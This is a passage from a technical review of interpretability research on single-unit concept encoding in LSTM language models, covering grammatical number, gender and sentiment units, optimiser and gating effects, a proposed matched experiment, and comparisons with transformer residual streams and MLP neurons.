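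The score stayed fairly high up to the word before the second noun, then fell to around zero, so number was still easy to read, but it was now that of "cars" instead of "boy". Classifiers that used only unit 776 or only unit 988 remained accurate throughout.

Ten units in the second layer had this short memory. Removing all ten together reduced performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. Removing units one at a time had not identified these ten because the others could compensate for the missing one.

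Lakretz and colleagues call this code distributed, but while the network was reading the subject, the subject's number could be decoded from each of the ten units alone, with scores above 0.9. The units may be closer to ten overlapping copies than to a mixture that makes sense only when they are combined, and each copy could also carry other information. Removing one unit at a time cannot distinguish copies from a mixture, because a network can keep working without one unit in either case.

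The two kinds of unit can also store different grammatical numbers. The long-range units almost always stored the correct one, even when the network predicted the wrong verb form. The team suspects that the short-range units interfered in those cases.

### Italian and French networks

A result from one network might not hold in others, so Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the search in 20 Italian LSTMs of the same size that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units by how much removing each one alone hurt performance, then removed the top unit, the top two and so on up to ten. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, performance fell to chance after two removals on average, and after fewer than four in every network.

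Performance then fell further, to about 10%, meaning that the networks chose the singular verb in most sentences. Singular seems to be the default when no unit signals a plural. A score of 50% after a removal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network is choosing at random.

In 19 of the 20 networks, the top unit stored grammatical number much as units 776 and 988 do. In seven of them, its value was positive for one number and negative for the other. In the remaining 12, it mainly encoded one of the two, so zeroing the top unit was a more drastic intervention in some networks than in others.

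The team also tested gender, which Italian adjectives share with the noun they describe. After three removals, average performance on the two kinds of hard sentence was close to chance, at 0.56 and 0.52.

Evidence also comes from intact networks, where the worries about setting units to zero do not apply. If only a few units can carry grammatical number over a distance, a network should have trouble carrying two numbers at once. In "the boy that the farmers near the father watch knows the daughters", it has to carry the number of "boy" until "knows" and that of "farmers" until "watch". When the two subjects differed in number, the Italian networks mostly gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, so they did worse than chance on that verb. They made far fewer errors when the first verb came before the second subject, so that the same units could carry one number after the other.

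Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, removed units one at a time from eight French LSTMs, again with 1,300 units each. The networks were trained on French Wikipedia, and three of them used the same word vectors for input and output. The researchers tested whether the networks matched an adjective or participle to the gender of its noun, as in "la robe est bleue" (the dress is blue). They separated the two by up to 11 words, or by a second noun with a different gender or number. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (2022) had found that a French LSTM handled gender differently for singular and plural nouns, and had suggested removing units to find the cause.

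Each network had between one and five critical units, typically two or three. Removing one of them lowered performance by more than 40% on some sentences with an interfering noun. In the network the team studied most closely, unit 1098 carried gender information in general, unit 870 carried it for plural nouns, and unit 958 tracked sentence structure, much like unit 1150 in the English network.

Removing units hurt performance on feminine nouns far more than on masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues explain this by suggesting that masculine is the default and is built into the weights, while feminine is held in memory. If so, removing units reveals only how the network stores feminine gender. The Italian networks had no such default for gender, so gender agreement alone does not produce one.

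### Deleting the sentiment unit and steering with it

Removing the sentiment unit seems to matter much less. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted it from the input of the classifier that labels reviews, then retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank was 91.87% without the unit and 91.76% with it. On three other collections of reviews, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. When they removed units in order of their weight in the classifier, starting with the largest, accuracy did not fall to what the sentiment unit achieves alone until only about 100 units were left.

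Unlike Lakretz and colleagues, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier and left it in the language model that read the review. Every gate and proposal in an LSTM depends on the whole hidden state, so what one cell holds can leave traces in thousands of others. The experiment showed that these traces are enough to recover sentiment, but it did not measure how much the language model relies on the unit.

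Sentiment could have an axis of its own even though most random sets of 100 units beat the sentiment unit. Suppose a unit's values for favourable and unfavourable reviews form two bell curves, with the threshold midway between them. The sentiment unit's 88.5% accuracy on the Treebank would then put each curve's average 1.2 standard deviations from the threshold. A unit whose averages lie only 0.12 standard deviations away would be right 55% of the time. But if 100 such units have independent noise, adding them up cancels most of it, and together they also reach 88.5%. A network can therefore have one unit that is ten times as informative as the others and still contain enough weakly informative units to replace it.

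These results confirm that this network encodes sentiment redundantly. Deleting inputs from a classifier can't show whether sentiment is also aligned with an axis.

Radford and colleagues did intervene in the language model itself, fixing the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote reviews. The samples they show with the unit at 1 are mostly praise. With it at −1, all the samples contain negative sentences, but some also contain positive ones. They suggest that the cause may be the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

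So the unit influences the text the network generates, even though a classifier can do without it. Both can be true because holding a unit at an extreme value affects all the others at every step, and units with traces of sentiment can shift with it. Radford and colleagues gave examples but no success rate, and did not try the same with other units or random directions. Neither team reported zeroing the unit inside the language model and measuring how much worse the model predicts the text of reviews, which would be a closer match to the number experiments.

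### Concepts with few units and concepts with many

The number of units also varies with the concept. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained probes on LSTM translation models and language models, with a mixed L1 and L2 penalty. For each grammatical category in the translation models, they counted the units that made up the top quarter of the probe's total weight. Months of the year took a couple of units, and question adverbs such as "where" took fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen each.

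These counts may depend as much on the categories as on the networks. There are twelve months but many thousands of nouns, and those nouns have little in common. A probe for nouns may use dozens of units because it has to combine many narrower groups of words, each of which could have its own unit.

Dalvi and colleagues also show how much the result of a removal depends on whether one retrains afterwards. They ranked the units of an English translation model by their importance for parts of speech and kept only 10% of them:

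| Units kept | Same probe, other units at zero | Probe retrained on the kept units |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

Retraining recovers most of the accuracy from the lowest-ranked units, even though the first column makes them look almost empty. That column measures what one particular probe relied on. The second column, like the experiment on the sentiment unit, measures what information is present. However, part-of-speech labels are an easy test. Giving each word its most frequent label is right 91.6% of the time, so the retrained probes may mainly be recognising words.

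The units that are easiest to label may not be the most important for the network's task. Dalvi and colleagues found that translation quality fell less when they removed the top units for parts of speech or word meaning than when they removed the units that recurred most clearly across separately trained models.

### Sentiment along a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, analysed the whole hidden state rather than individual units. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, a simpler gated design and plain recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. They then searched each network for fixed points, states that hardly change when the network receives no input.

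About 500 approximate fixed points found in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews lay close to a line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state toward one end and words like "horrible" toward the other, while neutral words barely moved it. The state's position on the line thus works as a running count of positive and negative words. Movement along the line took about 1,000 words to fade, compared with about 100 for the next slowest directions, and the average review had about 175 words. Two or three directions captured about 90% of the variation in the state.

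Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not check whether this line follows the axis of any unit. They compared it with the direction that the output weights read and with the direction in which the network adds up evidence, and it matched both. They describe the activity of single units as inscrutable at a glance, which suggests that no unit follows the line closely, but this is a judgement by eye. The direction of the line is a list of numbers, one per unit, so the check would only involve seeing whether one of them is far larger than expected by chance.

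Nearly all the networks, including most of the plain ones, found the same solution of holding sentiment along a line, so gates are not necessary for it. If the line turned out to be diagonal, involving many units rather than one, that would not count against the forgetting argument. These networks had only sentiment to store and did not need to erase it before the end of the review. They never had to clear one concept while keeping another, whereas the language model with the sentiment unit had much else to store.

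In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the stable states form a triangle when there are three classes, and the corresponding shape in N − 1 dimensions when there are N. This shape is also compatible with either a local or a distributed code. The points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form a triangle with one unit per class, and rotating the space can give an identical triangle in which every unit helps represent every class.

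### Does the pattern fit the forgetting argument?

Grammatical number lets us compare long and short storage of one property in one network. To get "the boy near the cars greets" right, the network has to keep the number of "boy" while its short-range units switch to that of "cars". The long-range units change on their own schedule, and they are few and specialised. The short-range units all change together at each new noun, so selective forgetting gives no reason to concentrate number in one of them, and it is spread across ten. The forgetting argument predicts both results. In their Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues speculate that gates favour local codes for simple features because each gate acts directly on one unit, and they propose testing the effect of gating in future work.

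The rarity of hard sentences is unlikely to fully explain why the network devotes few units to hard agreement. Lakretz and colleagues point to a network trained on an artificial language in which deeply nested sentences were common. That network also carried number in very few units.

Selective forgetting explains the months of the year less well, because a couple of units are enough to recognise a month even though the task requires no long memory. So something else can produce local codes in LSTMs, and it might also have contributed to the number units.

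French gender offers a more specific test, because adjectives have to match their noun in both gender and number. The forgetting argument does not predict whether two properties that a network keeps and forgets together will share units or have separate ones, while the theory of Dorrell and colleagues favours separate units. In at least three of the eight networks, one critical unit carried gender for singular nouns and another carried it for plural nouns, so gender was not separate from number. In at least three others, a single unit carried gender for both. This variety fits the forgetting argument better. But the network does not need to remember gender and number for exactly the same time, because the verb "est" or "sont" shows the number just before the adjective, while gender has to last one word longer. Sukumaran and colleagues also inferred each unit's role from which sentences its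 removal damaged, and a unit may carry information that this method does not reveal.

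## Separating gating from network size, optimiser and training data

The LSTMs with readable units differ from other networks in more than their gates. Some were narrow, some were trained with an optimiser that treats each weight separately, and all were trained on text in which the concept was useful. Any of these differences might explain why a single unit represents a concept, and each can be partly tested using existing networks.

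### Width

Karpathy and colleagues used up to 512 cells per layer, Lakretz and colleagues 650, and Radford and colleagues 4,096. The residual stream of the smallest GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 coordinates. The quotation and number units came from networks narrower than this GPT-2, but the sentiment unit came from a network more than five times as wide.

The networks with quotation cells had fewer than 512 cells per layer, because Karpathy and colleagues gave their deeper networks the same number of parameters as a one-layer LSTM with 512 cells. By that count, their best LSTM for the Linux code had two layers of about 310 cells each, and their best one for *War and Peace* had three layers of about 240 each.

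Superposition theory gives a reason to expect less readable units in a small network than in a large one. Suppose a network stores its concepts in random directions, and k other concepts are active at once, each with strength 1. Two random directions in n dimensions have a cosine of about 1/√n, so reading one concept picks up noise of about √(k/n) from the others. With 20 other concepts active, the noise is 0.56 in a network of 64 units, 0.18 with 650 and 0.07 with 4,096. A narrow network must therefore drop some concepts or tolerate more interference.

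The comparison assumes that networks of different widths store the same number of concepts, but a narrow network may drop the least important ones, as some of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did. Extra width alone also doesn't align concepts with single units, because concepts can be at right angles to one another and still lie at any angle to the units.

Small networks make readable units easier to find. Lakretz and colleagues could remove all 1,300 units one at a time. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) used LSTMs with three to eight units, and in some experiments just one, to process nested brackets. A researcher can plot every unit of a network that small on one page.

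Small networks also make alignment by chance more likely. The best-aligned of 4,096 axes has a cosine of about 0.06 with a random direction, but the best of 64 has about 0.3 and the best of eight about 0.65. A network with one unit has only one axis, so everything it stores lies along that axis. A readable unit in a tiny network is therefore weak evidence about gates.

### Small GRUs that store tokens by size

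In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues varied the width of a gated network while keeping the task fixed. They trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read a random sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat it. While repeating the sequence, each network received its previous output as input. The smallest network repeated 95% of new sequences without error, and those with 128 units or more repeated practically all of them.

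The team first looked for a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence. Since these directions need not align with the units, they trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then ran the GRU on two sequences, copied the coordinates for some positions from one final state to the other, and checked whether the GRU produced exactly the right mixture of the two sequences. In a second version, they looked for directions that represent pairs of neighbouring tokens.

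Both versions failed in the networks with 48 and 64 units. These networks used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred and marked its position by magnitude. If C and A are the directions for the tokens c and a, the sequence "c a c" could become

```
1·C + 0.1·A + 0.01·C
```

The network outputs the token with the largest contribution, receives it back as input, subtracts its contribution and finds the next largest. No unit or direction carries the third token alone, because the first and third tokens add up along the same direction. To test this, Csordás and colleagues replaced a token by subtracting its direction and adding another token's, scaled for the position. The table shows how often each intervention gave the intended sequence.

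| Units | Directions for single positions | Directions for pairs | Scaled replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Scaled replacement also works in the large networks, probably because it can approximate their gates closely enough. Its success therefore doesn't show that these networks store position by magnitude.

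Giving 30 tokens a separate direction for each of nine positions takes 270 directions, which is a lot for 64 units. Marking position by magnitude takes only 30. Output feedback also matters. When the team trained GRUs of the same small sizes without feeding their outputs back, the networks could not remove one token at a time, and they used separate directions for the positions.

In the 64-unit GRU, the gates all closed gradually and together as the sequence went on. Gates that move together act much like one gate for the whole memory, which does not single out any axes. In the 1,024-unit GRU, different gates closed sharply at different times, and each froze its unit's current contents. The token at each position was therefore stored in its own group of units, in what Csordás and colleagues call "axis-aligned subspaces".

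This is good evidence that per-unit gates can sort information by unit, and that a network may need to be wide enough before it uses them this way. But this sorting doesn't give single units a meaning, because dividing 1,024 units evenly leaves over a hundred for each position, and the token can be spread across that group in any mixture. Csordás and colleagues also consider it unclear whether networks trained on more realistic tasks store information by magnitude.

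### How an optimiser can single out axes

After each batch of text, an optimiser uses the gradient g, which gives the slope of the error with respect to every weight, to adjust the weights w. Plain gradient descent takes a step in proportion to the gradient. RMSProp divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are:

```
gradient descent:   w ← w − η g

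RMSProp:            v ← β v + (1 − β) g²
                    w ← w − η g / √v
```

Here η is the learning rate, β sets how slowly the estimate v changes, and the square, square root and division are elementwise. Adam also replaces g in the last line with a running average of recent gradients.

Adam's step depends on the choice of coordinates. If two weights have a gradient of (1, 0.1), gradient descent changes the first ten times as much as the second. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it changes both equally, in the direction (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78). Adam again steps along (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates, so the second weight no longer changes. Gradient descent takes the same step in both coordinate systems.

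*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that rotating the weights rotates the path of gradient descent but not that of Adam. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that computed the same function but stored the weights of their attention heads in rotated coordinates. The copies stayed together under gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56%.

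None of this means that Adam aligns concepts with axes. In the example, its step in the original coordinates ran along a diagonal, which if anything seems to favour spreading a concept over both weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether Adam favours alignment in practice, and the residual stream is a convenient place to test this because its equations themselves hardly single out any axes.

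### Adam and the residual stream

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues studied the residual stream of a transformer with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. They summarised this with kurtosis, a measure of how much a few large values dominate a set of numbers. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, the value expected if features pointed in random directions. The trained model's residual stream had a far higher kurtosis, but randomly rotating the recorded values reduced it to almost exactly 3.

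Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. The extreme coordinates remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. Rotating the finished model's weights barely changed its performance, which is evidence against the idea that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues also trained models with a fixed random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models predicted text as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the layers compute in, but they almost disappeared when each point had a different rotation. The special axes thus followed the coordinates of the layers' weights. Adam uses the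 same coordinates, so Elhage and colleagues suspected it, but they had not trained a model without it.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent gradients without rescaling each weight's update. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. The gradient descent model was trained to the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps, so a lack of training doesn't explain the difference.

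The result is very clear for this small model, but kurtosis detects unusually large coordinates, which need not track anything a person can name. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features align with these coordinates, but they list how Adam causes this as an open question.

Adam may also benefit from axes that already matter. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of all their weights.

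In an LSTM, the effects of the optimiser and the network's equations are hard to tell apart. Adam's path is unaffected by reordering the units or flipping their signs, and these are exactly the changes of coordinates that the LSTM's equations allow. The optimiser and the equations therefore single out the same axes. If a concept lies along one of these axes in a network trained with Adam, we can't tell from its position alone which was responsible.

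### How the LSTMs with readable units were trained

Karpathy and colleagues used RMSProp, and Radford and colleagues used Adam, so the optimiser remains a possible cause of the readable units in both networks. Radford and colleagues also used weight normalisation, another way in which training treated units individually, because it gives each unit's incoming weights a separate learned length.

The network in which Lakretz and colleagues found the number units is more useful here. They took it from *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018), which used the code of a standard PyTorch example for word-level language models. In a PyTorch forum thread, *What is the word_language_model example's Optimizer?*, a user asks about the example's learning rate of 20, and the answer describes the example's update as "a vanilla gradient descent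 step". Another thread, *Word language model, modified*, quotes the line of code for this update, which only changes each weight by the learning rate times its gradient.

The English network's learning rate also suggests plain gradient descent. Yang (2019), in course slides with the same title as the paper, gives the rate as 20, chosen from 1, 5, 10 and 20. Adam's first step changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate, so a rate of 20 would wreck a network whose weights start well below 1. Gulordava and colleagues therefore almost certainly used plain gradient descent.

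| Network | Units per layer | Optimiser | Rescales each weight separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy and colleagues, quotation cells | up to 512 | RMSProp | yes |
| Lakretz and colleagues, number units | 650 | gradient descent (inferred) | no |
| Radford and colleagues, sentiment unit | 4,096 | Adam | yes |
| Csordás and colleagues, groups of units for positions | 1,024 | AdamW, a variant of Adam | yes |

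If the inference is right, an LSTM can develop units that it depends on for a single concept without Adam or RMSProp. This counts substantially against the optimiser as a general explanation, because the number units are also the case best supported by removal experiments. Adam may still have contributed to the sentiment unit, and RMSProp to the quotation cells.

### Dropout

Dropout also acts on individual units, so it too can treat the unit axes differently from other directions. But it should discourage a network from relying on one unit. If dropout removes a random fifth of the units and scales up the others to compensate, a concept of strength 1 held in one unit has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Spreading the concept evenly over ten units reduces that standard deviation to 0.16.

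The English network developed number units despite a dropout rate of 0.2. Dropout may have discouraged them only mildly, because the PyTorch example applies it to the outputs a layer passes on, not to its memory cells. When a number unit is dropped, the prediction at that step can't use its output, but its cell keeps the value. Karpathy and colleagues chose the dropout rate separately for each model, while Radford and colleagues mention no dropout in their training details.

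### Concepts that predict the text well

One explanation based on training data is that sentiment has its own unit because it is so useful for predicting reviews. Usefulness certainly influences what a network learns. Radford and colleagues' model did very well at classifying the sentiment of film and product reviews, but it was not noticeably better than other methods that learn without labels at judging whether a sentence is subjective. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books to preserve the exact sentiment of a review.

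Under superposition theory, a network with more concepts to represent than units should give its most important concepts directions free of interference from the others. But rotating all the directions together would leave them equally free of interference, so explaining why they line up with single units still requires an operation that treats units separately, such as a gate, the tanh or Adam's rescaling.

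The way the English LSTM stores grammatical number suggests that usefulness does not determine whether information gets one unit or many. Predicting text requires the number of a nearby noun far more often than it requires carrying number past another noun. Gulordava and colleagues found only 41 usable sentences when they searched an annotated collection of English text for agreement across at least three words. Yet the LSTM used about ten units for the number of a nearby noun and only two to carry number past another noun, the reverse of what we would expect if the most useful information got its own unit.

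Training data can also affect units through the gates, because the text determines how long a concept stays relevant and what else the network can forget in the meantime. The Amazon reviews average about 460 bytes, so a review's overall tone can stay useful for hundreds of steps. Sentiment is both a very useful concept and one of the longest-lasting, so the sentiment unit can't show which property matters.

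Planting artificial markers in ordinary text could separate usefulness from selective forgetting as explanations for dedicated units. One marker would affect many predictions, but only over the next two or three words. Another would affect a single prediction a hundred words later, with its timing independent of everything else. If usefulness leads to a dedicated unit, the first marker should get one, whereas if selective forgetting does, the second is more likely to.

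### A matched experiment

To isolate the gates, one would train four networks that are as similar as possible. They would have the same width, text and order of examples, and all would compute hₜ = tanh(cₜ), with no output gate. Only the memory update would differ:

```
gate per unit:    cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g
shared gate:      cₜ = mean(f) cₜ₋₁ + mean(i) g
rotated gates:    cₜ = Rᵀ( f ⊙ R cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ R g )
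no gates:         cₜ = α cₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) g
```

R is a random rotation that stays fixed throughout training, Rᵀ undoes it, and α is a constant. The shared-gate network has exactly as many weights as the first network because it computes a value for every unit, but it then averages those values, so it can only keep or clear its whole memory at once.

The rotated network is the most informative of the four because its gates act along the axes of R, while tanh still acts along the axes of the units. In an ordinary LSTM the two sets of axes coincide, so inspection can't separate the effects of gating from those of tanh. In the rotated network, a concept that gating has aligned should lie along one of the gates' axes and be spread across the units.

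Each design would need to be trained with two optimisers, Adam and one that does not depend on the coordinates. Plain gradient descent qualifies but may be very slow. Singh describes scalar-Adam, which is closer to Adam but divides every step by a single number computed from the average squared gradient. One can also move gradually between Adam and scalar-Adam. When Singh did this while reconstructing a matrix from incomplete measurements, the solutions changed steadily.

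A few details could spoil the comparison. Karpathy and colleagues drew their initial weights uniformly from the range −0.08 to 0.08, which treats the axes slightly differently from the diagonals. Drawing them from a normal distribution avoids this. The comparison would also have to leave out dropout and weight normalisation.

With the same number of units as the gated network, the ungated network has only about a third as many weights in its memory update. Matching parameters instead, as Karpathy and colleagues did, gives a plain network of about 1,040 units for a 512-cell LSTM, but the chance of alignment changes with width. Running both versions would show whether this matters.

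Without gates, a network may also fail to learn the concept at all. Gulordava and colleagues trained 68 LSTMs per language and found that models that predicted text better in general also handled agreement better, with absolute correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. A poor language model may therefore lack a number unit because it doesn't track number. The comparison should only include concepts that a probe can read about equally well from the full state of every network.

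The experiment would run the rotation test on both the units' axes and the gates' axes, and measure the damage from removing the best axis. Ten random starts for each combination of design and optimiser would require 80 networks, slightly more than Karpathy and colleagues trained in 2015.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Concepts match single axes only in the networks with a gate per unit or rotated gates, and in the latter they follow the gates' axes, under both optimisers | Separate gates cause the alignment |
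| Concepts match single units in all four networks under both optimisers, and stay on the units' axes when the gates rotate | The tanh is enough |
| Concepts match single units only under Adam, with or without gates | The optimiser causes the alignment |
| The shared-gate network does as well as the one with a gate per unit, and the ungated network does worse | Control over the memory matters, but separate gates do not |
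| No network beats random rotations | These causes are not enough for the chosen concepts and text |

The causes may also combine. If alignment is strongest with both separate gates and Adam, the differences in alignment between conditions would show how much each contributes.

No published study seems to have separated gating from network size, optimiser and training data, though several have done parts of this comparison. Elhage and colleagues trained with fixed rotations, and Caples and Neuhaus swapped the optimiser, but both studied transformers and measured large coordinates rather than nameable concepts. Csordás and colleagues varied the width of a gated network without changing the gates or the optimiser.

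The easiest place to start may be with Gulordava and colleagues, who trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs on the same Wikipedia text, trying 200 and 650 units. The plain networks did worse overall. If some of them can still keep track of grammatical number past an interfering noun, removing their units one at a time would show whether they too depend on one or two units.

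## Comparing with transformers on equal terms

Readable units in LSTMs seemed to need a special explanation partly because transformers appeared to have so few of them. The usual comparison is between an LSTM's memory cells and the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, which favours the LSTM. An LSTM applies gates and a tanh to each cell separately, while a transformer's layers read the stream through matrices, so the transformer's design gives individual coordinates little special status. The tanh could give the LSTM an advantage even if the gates did nothing for readability.

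### Which vectors to compare

The residual stream is the natural counterpart of the cell state in role, since both are running vectors that the network reads from and adds to. But the cell state runs from word to word through a text, while the residual stream runs from layer to layer at a single word. When an LSTM reaches the verb in "the boy near the cars greets", it must still have the grammatical number of "boy" in its memory. A transformer can use attention to fetch the number from the position of "boy". Selective forgetting favours one concept per unit when a network must keep one concept in a vector for many steps while clearing others, and a transformer has much less need to do this.

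If we instead match units by the operations that produce them, an LSTM's units correspond to a transformer's MLP neurons, since both are outputs of elementwise functions. MLP neurons have no memory because the network computes them afresh at every position in every layer, so selective forgetting cannot explain why one is readable. If readable MLP neurons are common, elementwise functions can evidently make units readable without forgetting.

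| Vector | How long it lasts | Elementwise operations on it |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell state | from word to word | forget gate, tanh |
| Transformer residual stream | from layer to layer | only the gains of the normalisation |
| LSTM hidden state | computed afresh at each word | tanh, output gate |
| Transformer MLP neurons | computed afresh at each word and layer | GELU or a similar function, often with a gate |

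Comparing an LSTM's memory with a transformer's doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because it measures the combined effect of every difference between the designs, including attention. Comparing LSTM units with MLP neurons doesn't isolate it either, but it is a fairer test of whether LSTMs are unusual at all, because the equations single out individual units in both.

### Rotation tests on the residual stream

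De Varda and colleagues rotated the residual streams of 12 language models, including four sizes of GPT-2 and three of Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent model. They recorded the stream after each block and averaged it over the tokens of a sentence or word. For each target, such as a unit of another model, they picked the coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on one set of texts, then measured that correlation on other texts. They repeated this after random rotations and after a rotation trained to maximize the match.

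The average correlation between models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it appeared in every pair of models. The table gives this difference for five kinds of linguistic feature, and the correlation after the trained rotation.

| Feature | Original axes minus random rotation | Models that favoured the original axes | Correlation after trained rotation |
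|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Well-formed sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The emotional ratings come closest to sentiment. They record how pleasant and how exciting people find the thing a word refers to, and how much in control it makes them feel. The trained rotation shows that the stream contains directions for these properties, and one rotation per layer served all the features about equally well. The original axes did much worse, so these models don't seem to have a coordinate that tracks pleasantness the way the LSTM's unit tracked sentiment. However, the language models had learned from general text and read single words in a fixed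 phrase, while the LSTM had learned only from product reviews and read entire reviews.

The grammar test could not have found a unit that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, like the LSTM's unit 776. The test labels each sentence as well formed or not, and its agreement sentences come in pairs with the same subject, one with the correct verb form and one with the wrong form. A coordinate that tracked the subject's number perfectly would therefore not correlate with the label.

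The random rotations also scored higher than expected. If the stream varied equally in all directions, the best of 768 axes (the width of the smallest GPT-2) would correlate at only about 0.12 with a random direction. A score of 0.25 suggests that a few directions account for much of the variation, so almost any axis picks up some of it. The same may have happened with sentiment in the review LSTM.

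### What the small difference means

The comparison between models averages over all units, which can hide a few that match very well. Suppose 97% of a model's units have a best-match correlation of 0.25, as after a random rotation, and the other 3% each have a counterpart with a correlation of 0.9. The average is then 0.27, which is the measured value, but it would also be 0.27 if every unit matched slightly better than chance.

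Karpathy estimated that about 5% of his LSTM cells were readable, so an LSTM might do little better on this test. The feature tests are more informative about dedicated units because they select the single best coordinate for each feature, so they would have revealed a coordinate devoted to pleasantness.

De Varda and colleagues found that information about a feature is somewhat concentrated in the original coordinates. They trained a linear readout for each feature with an L2 penalty, which, unlike an L1 penalty, does not itself push the weight onto a few coordinates. In every model, a few coordinates had a larger share of the readout's weight before random rotations than after them.

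Most of the advantage of the original axes comes from training. Across five sizes of the transformer Pythia, it averaged 0.003 before training, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps. De Varda and colleagues mention the Adam optimiser as a possible cause. They also suggest that a coordinate of the residual stream may inherit the tuning of a few MLP neurons if it gets most of its input from them. In that case, the slight advantage of the original axes would be a by-product of the elementwise function in the MLP blocks.

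In image networks, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues wonder whether this has to do with language, which may force a network to reuse the same units for many purposes. Another possible reason is that convolutional image networks usually apply an elementwise function to the units that researchers compare, while a transformer's residual stream has no such step. An LSTM trained on text would help decide between these explanations, because it combines language with elementwise operations on its memory.

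### Agreement in MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues compared different sets of coordinates within one transformer, Llama 3.1 8B, on subject–verb agreement. Some of their sentences, such as "the secretaries near the cars have", use the same construction as those in the LSTM experiments. They estimated how much each coordinate influenced the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the most influential, and set the rest to their average values. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

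Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice. With a better method of ranking the neurons, about 200 reproduced the preference almost perfectly, and fixing those 200 while leaving the others alone almost eliminated it. When they used the coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs instead of the neurons, they needed about 100 times as many coordinates.

An MLP block's output is its neurons' values multiplied by a matrix, so the neurons and outputs come from the same network, with the same training text and optimiser. The main difference is that an elementwise function acts on the neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why so few neurons suffice. Each block also has 3.5 times as many neurons as outputs, but this could hardly account for a factor of 100. The comparison is good evidence that an elementwise step helps concentrate a concept in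 few units, in a network that never has to forget selectively.

The figure of 100 neurons is harder to compare with the LSTM result, where removing a single unit could reduce accuracy to chance, because the two studies used different tests. Lakretz and colleagues removed one unit and left the other 1,299 working, while Arora and colleagues disabled nearly all neurons and counted how many had to stay active. A unit can be necessary for agreement without being sufficient, as with the LSTM's two number units, which also depend on a unit that tracks sentence structure.

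The networks also differ in size. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 100 of them make up 0.02%, while two of 1,300 units make up 0.15%. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron once for each position at which it mattered, so there may be fewer than 100 distinct neurons. However, the attention layers kept working throughout and can carry the subject's number to the verb without the MLP neurons, so the 100 neurons are only part of the mechanism.

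One could apply the same procedure to the LSTM by holding all but a few units at their average values and measuring how much of the agreement remains. This would give a number that can be compared with the transformer's, at least for one type of sentence.

### How many neurons have one meaning

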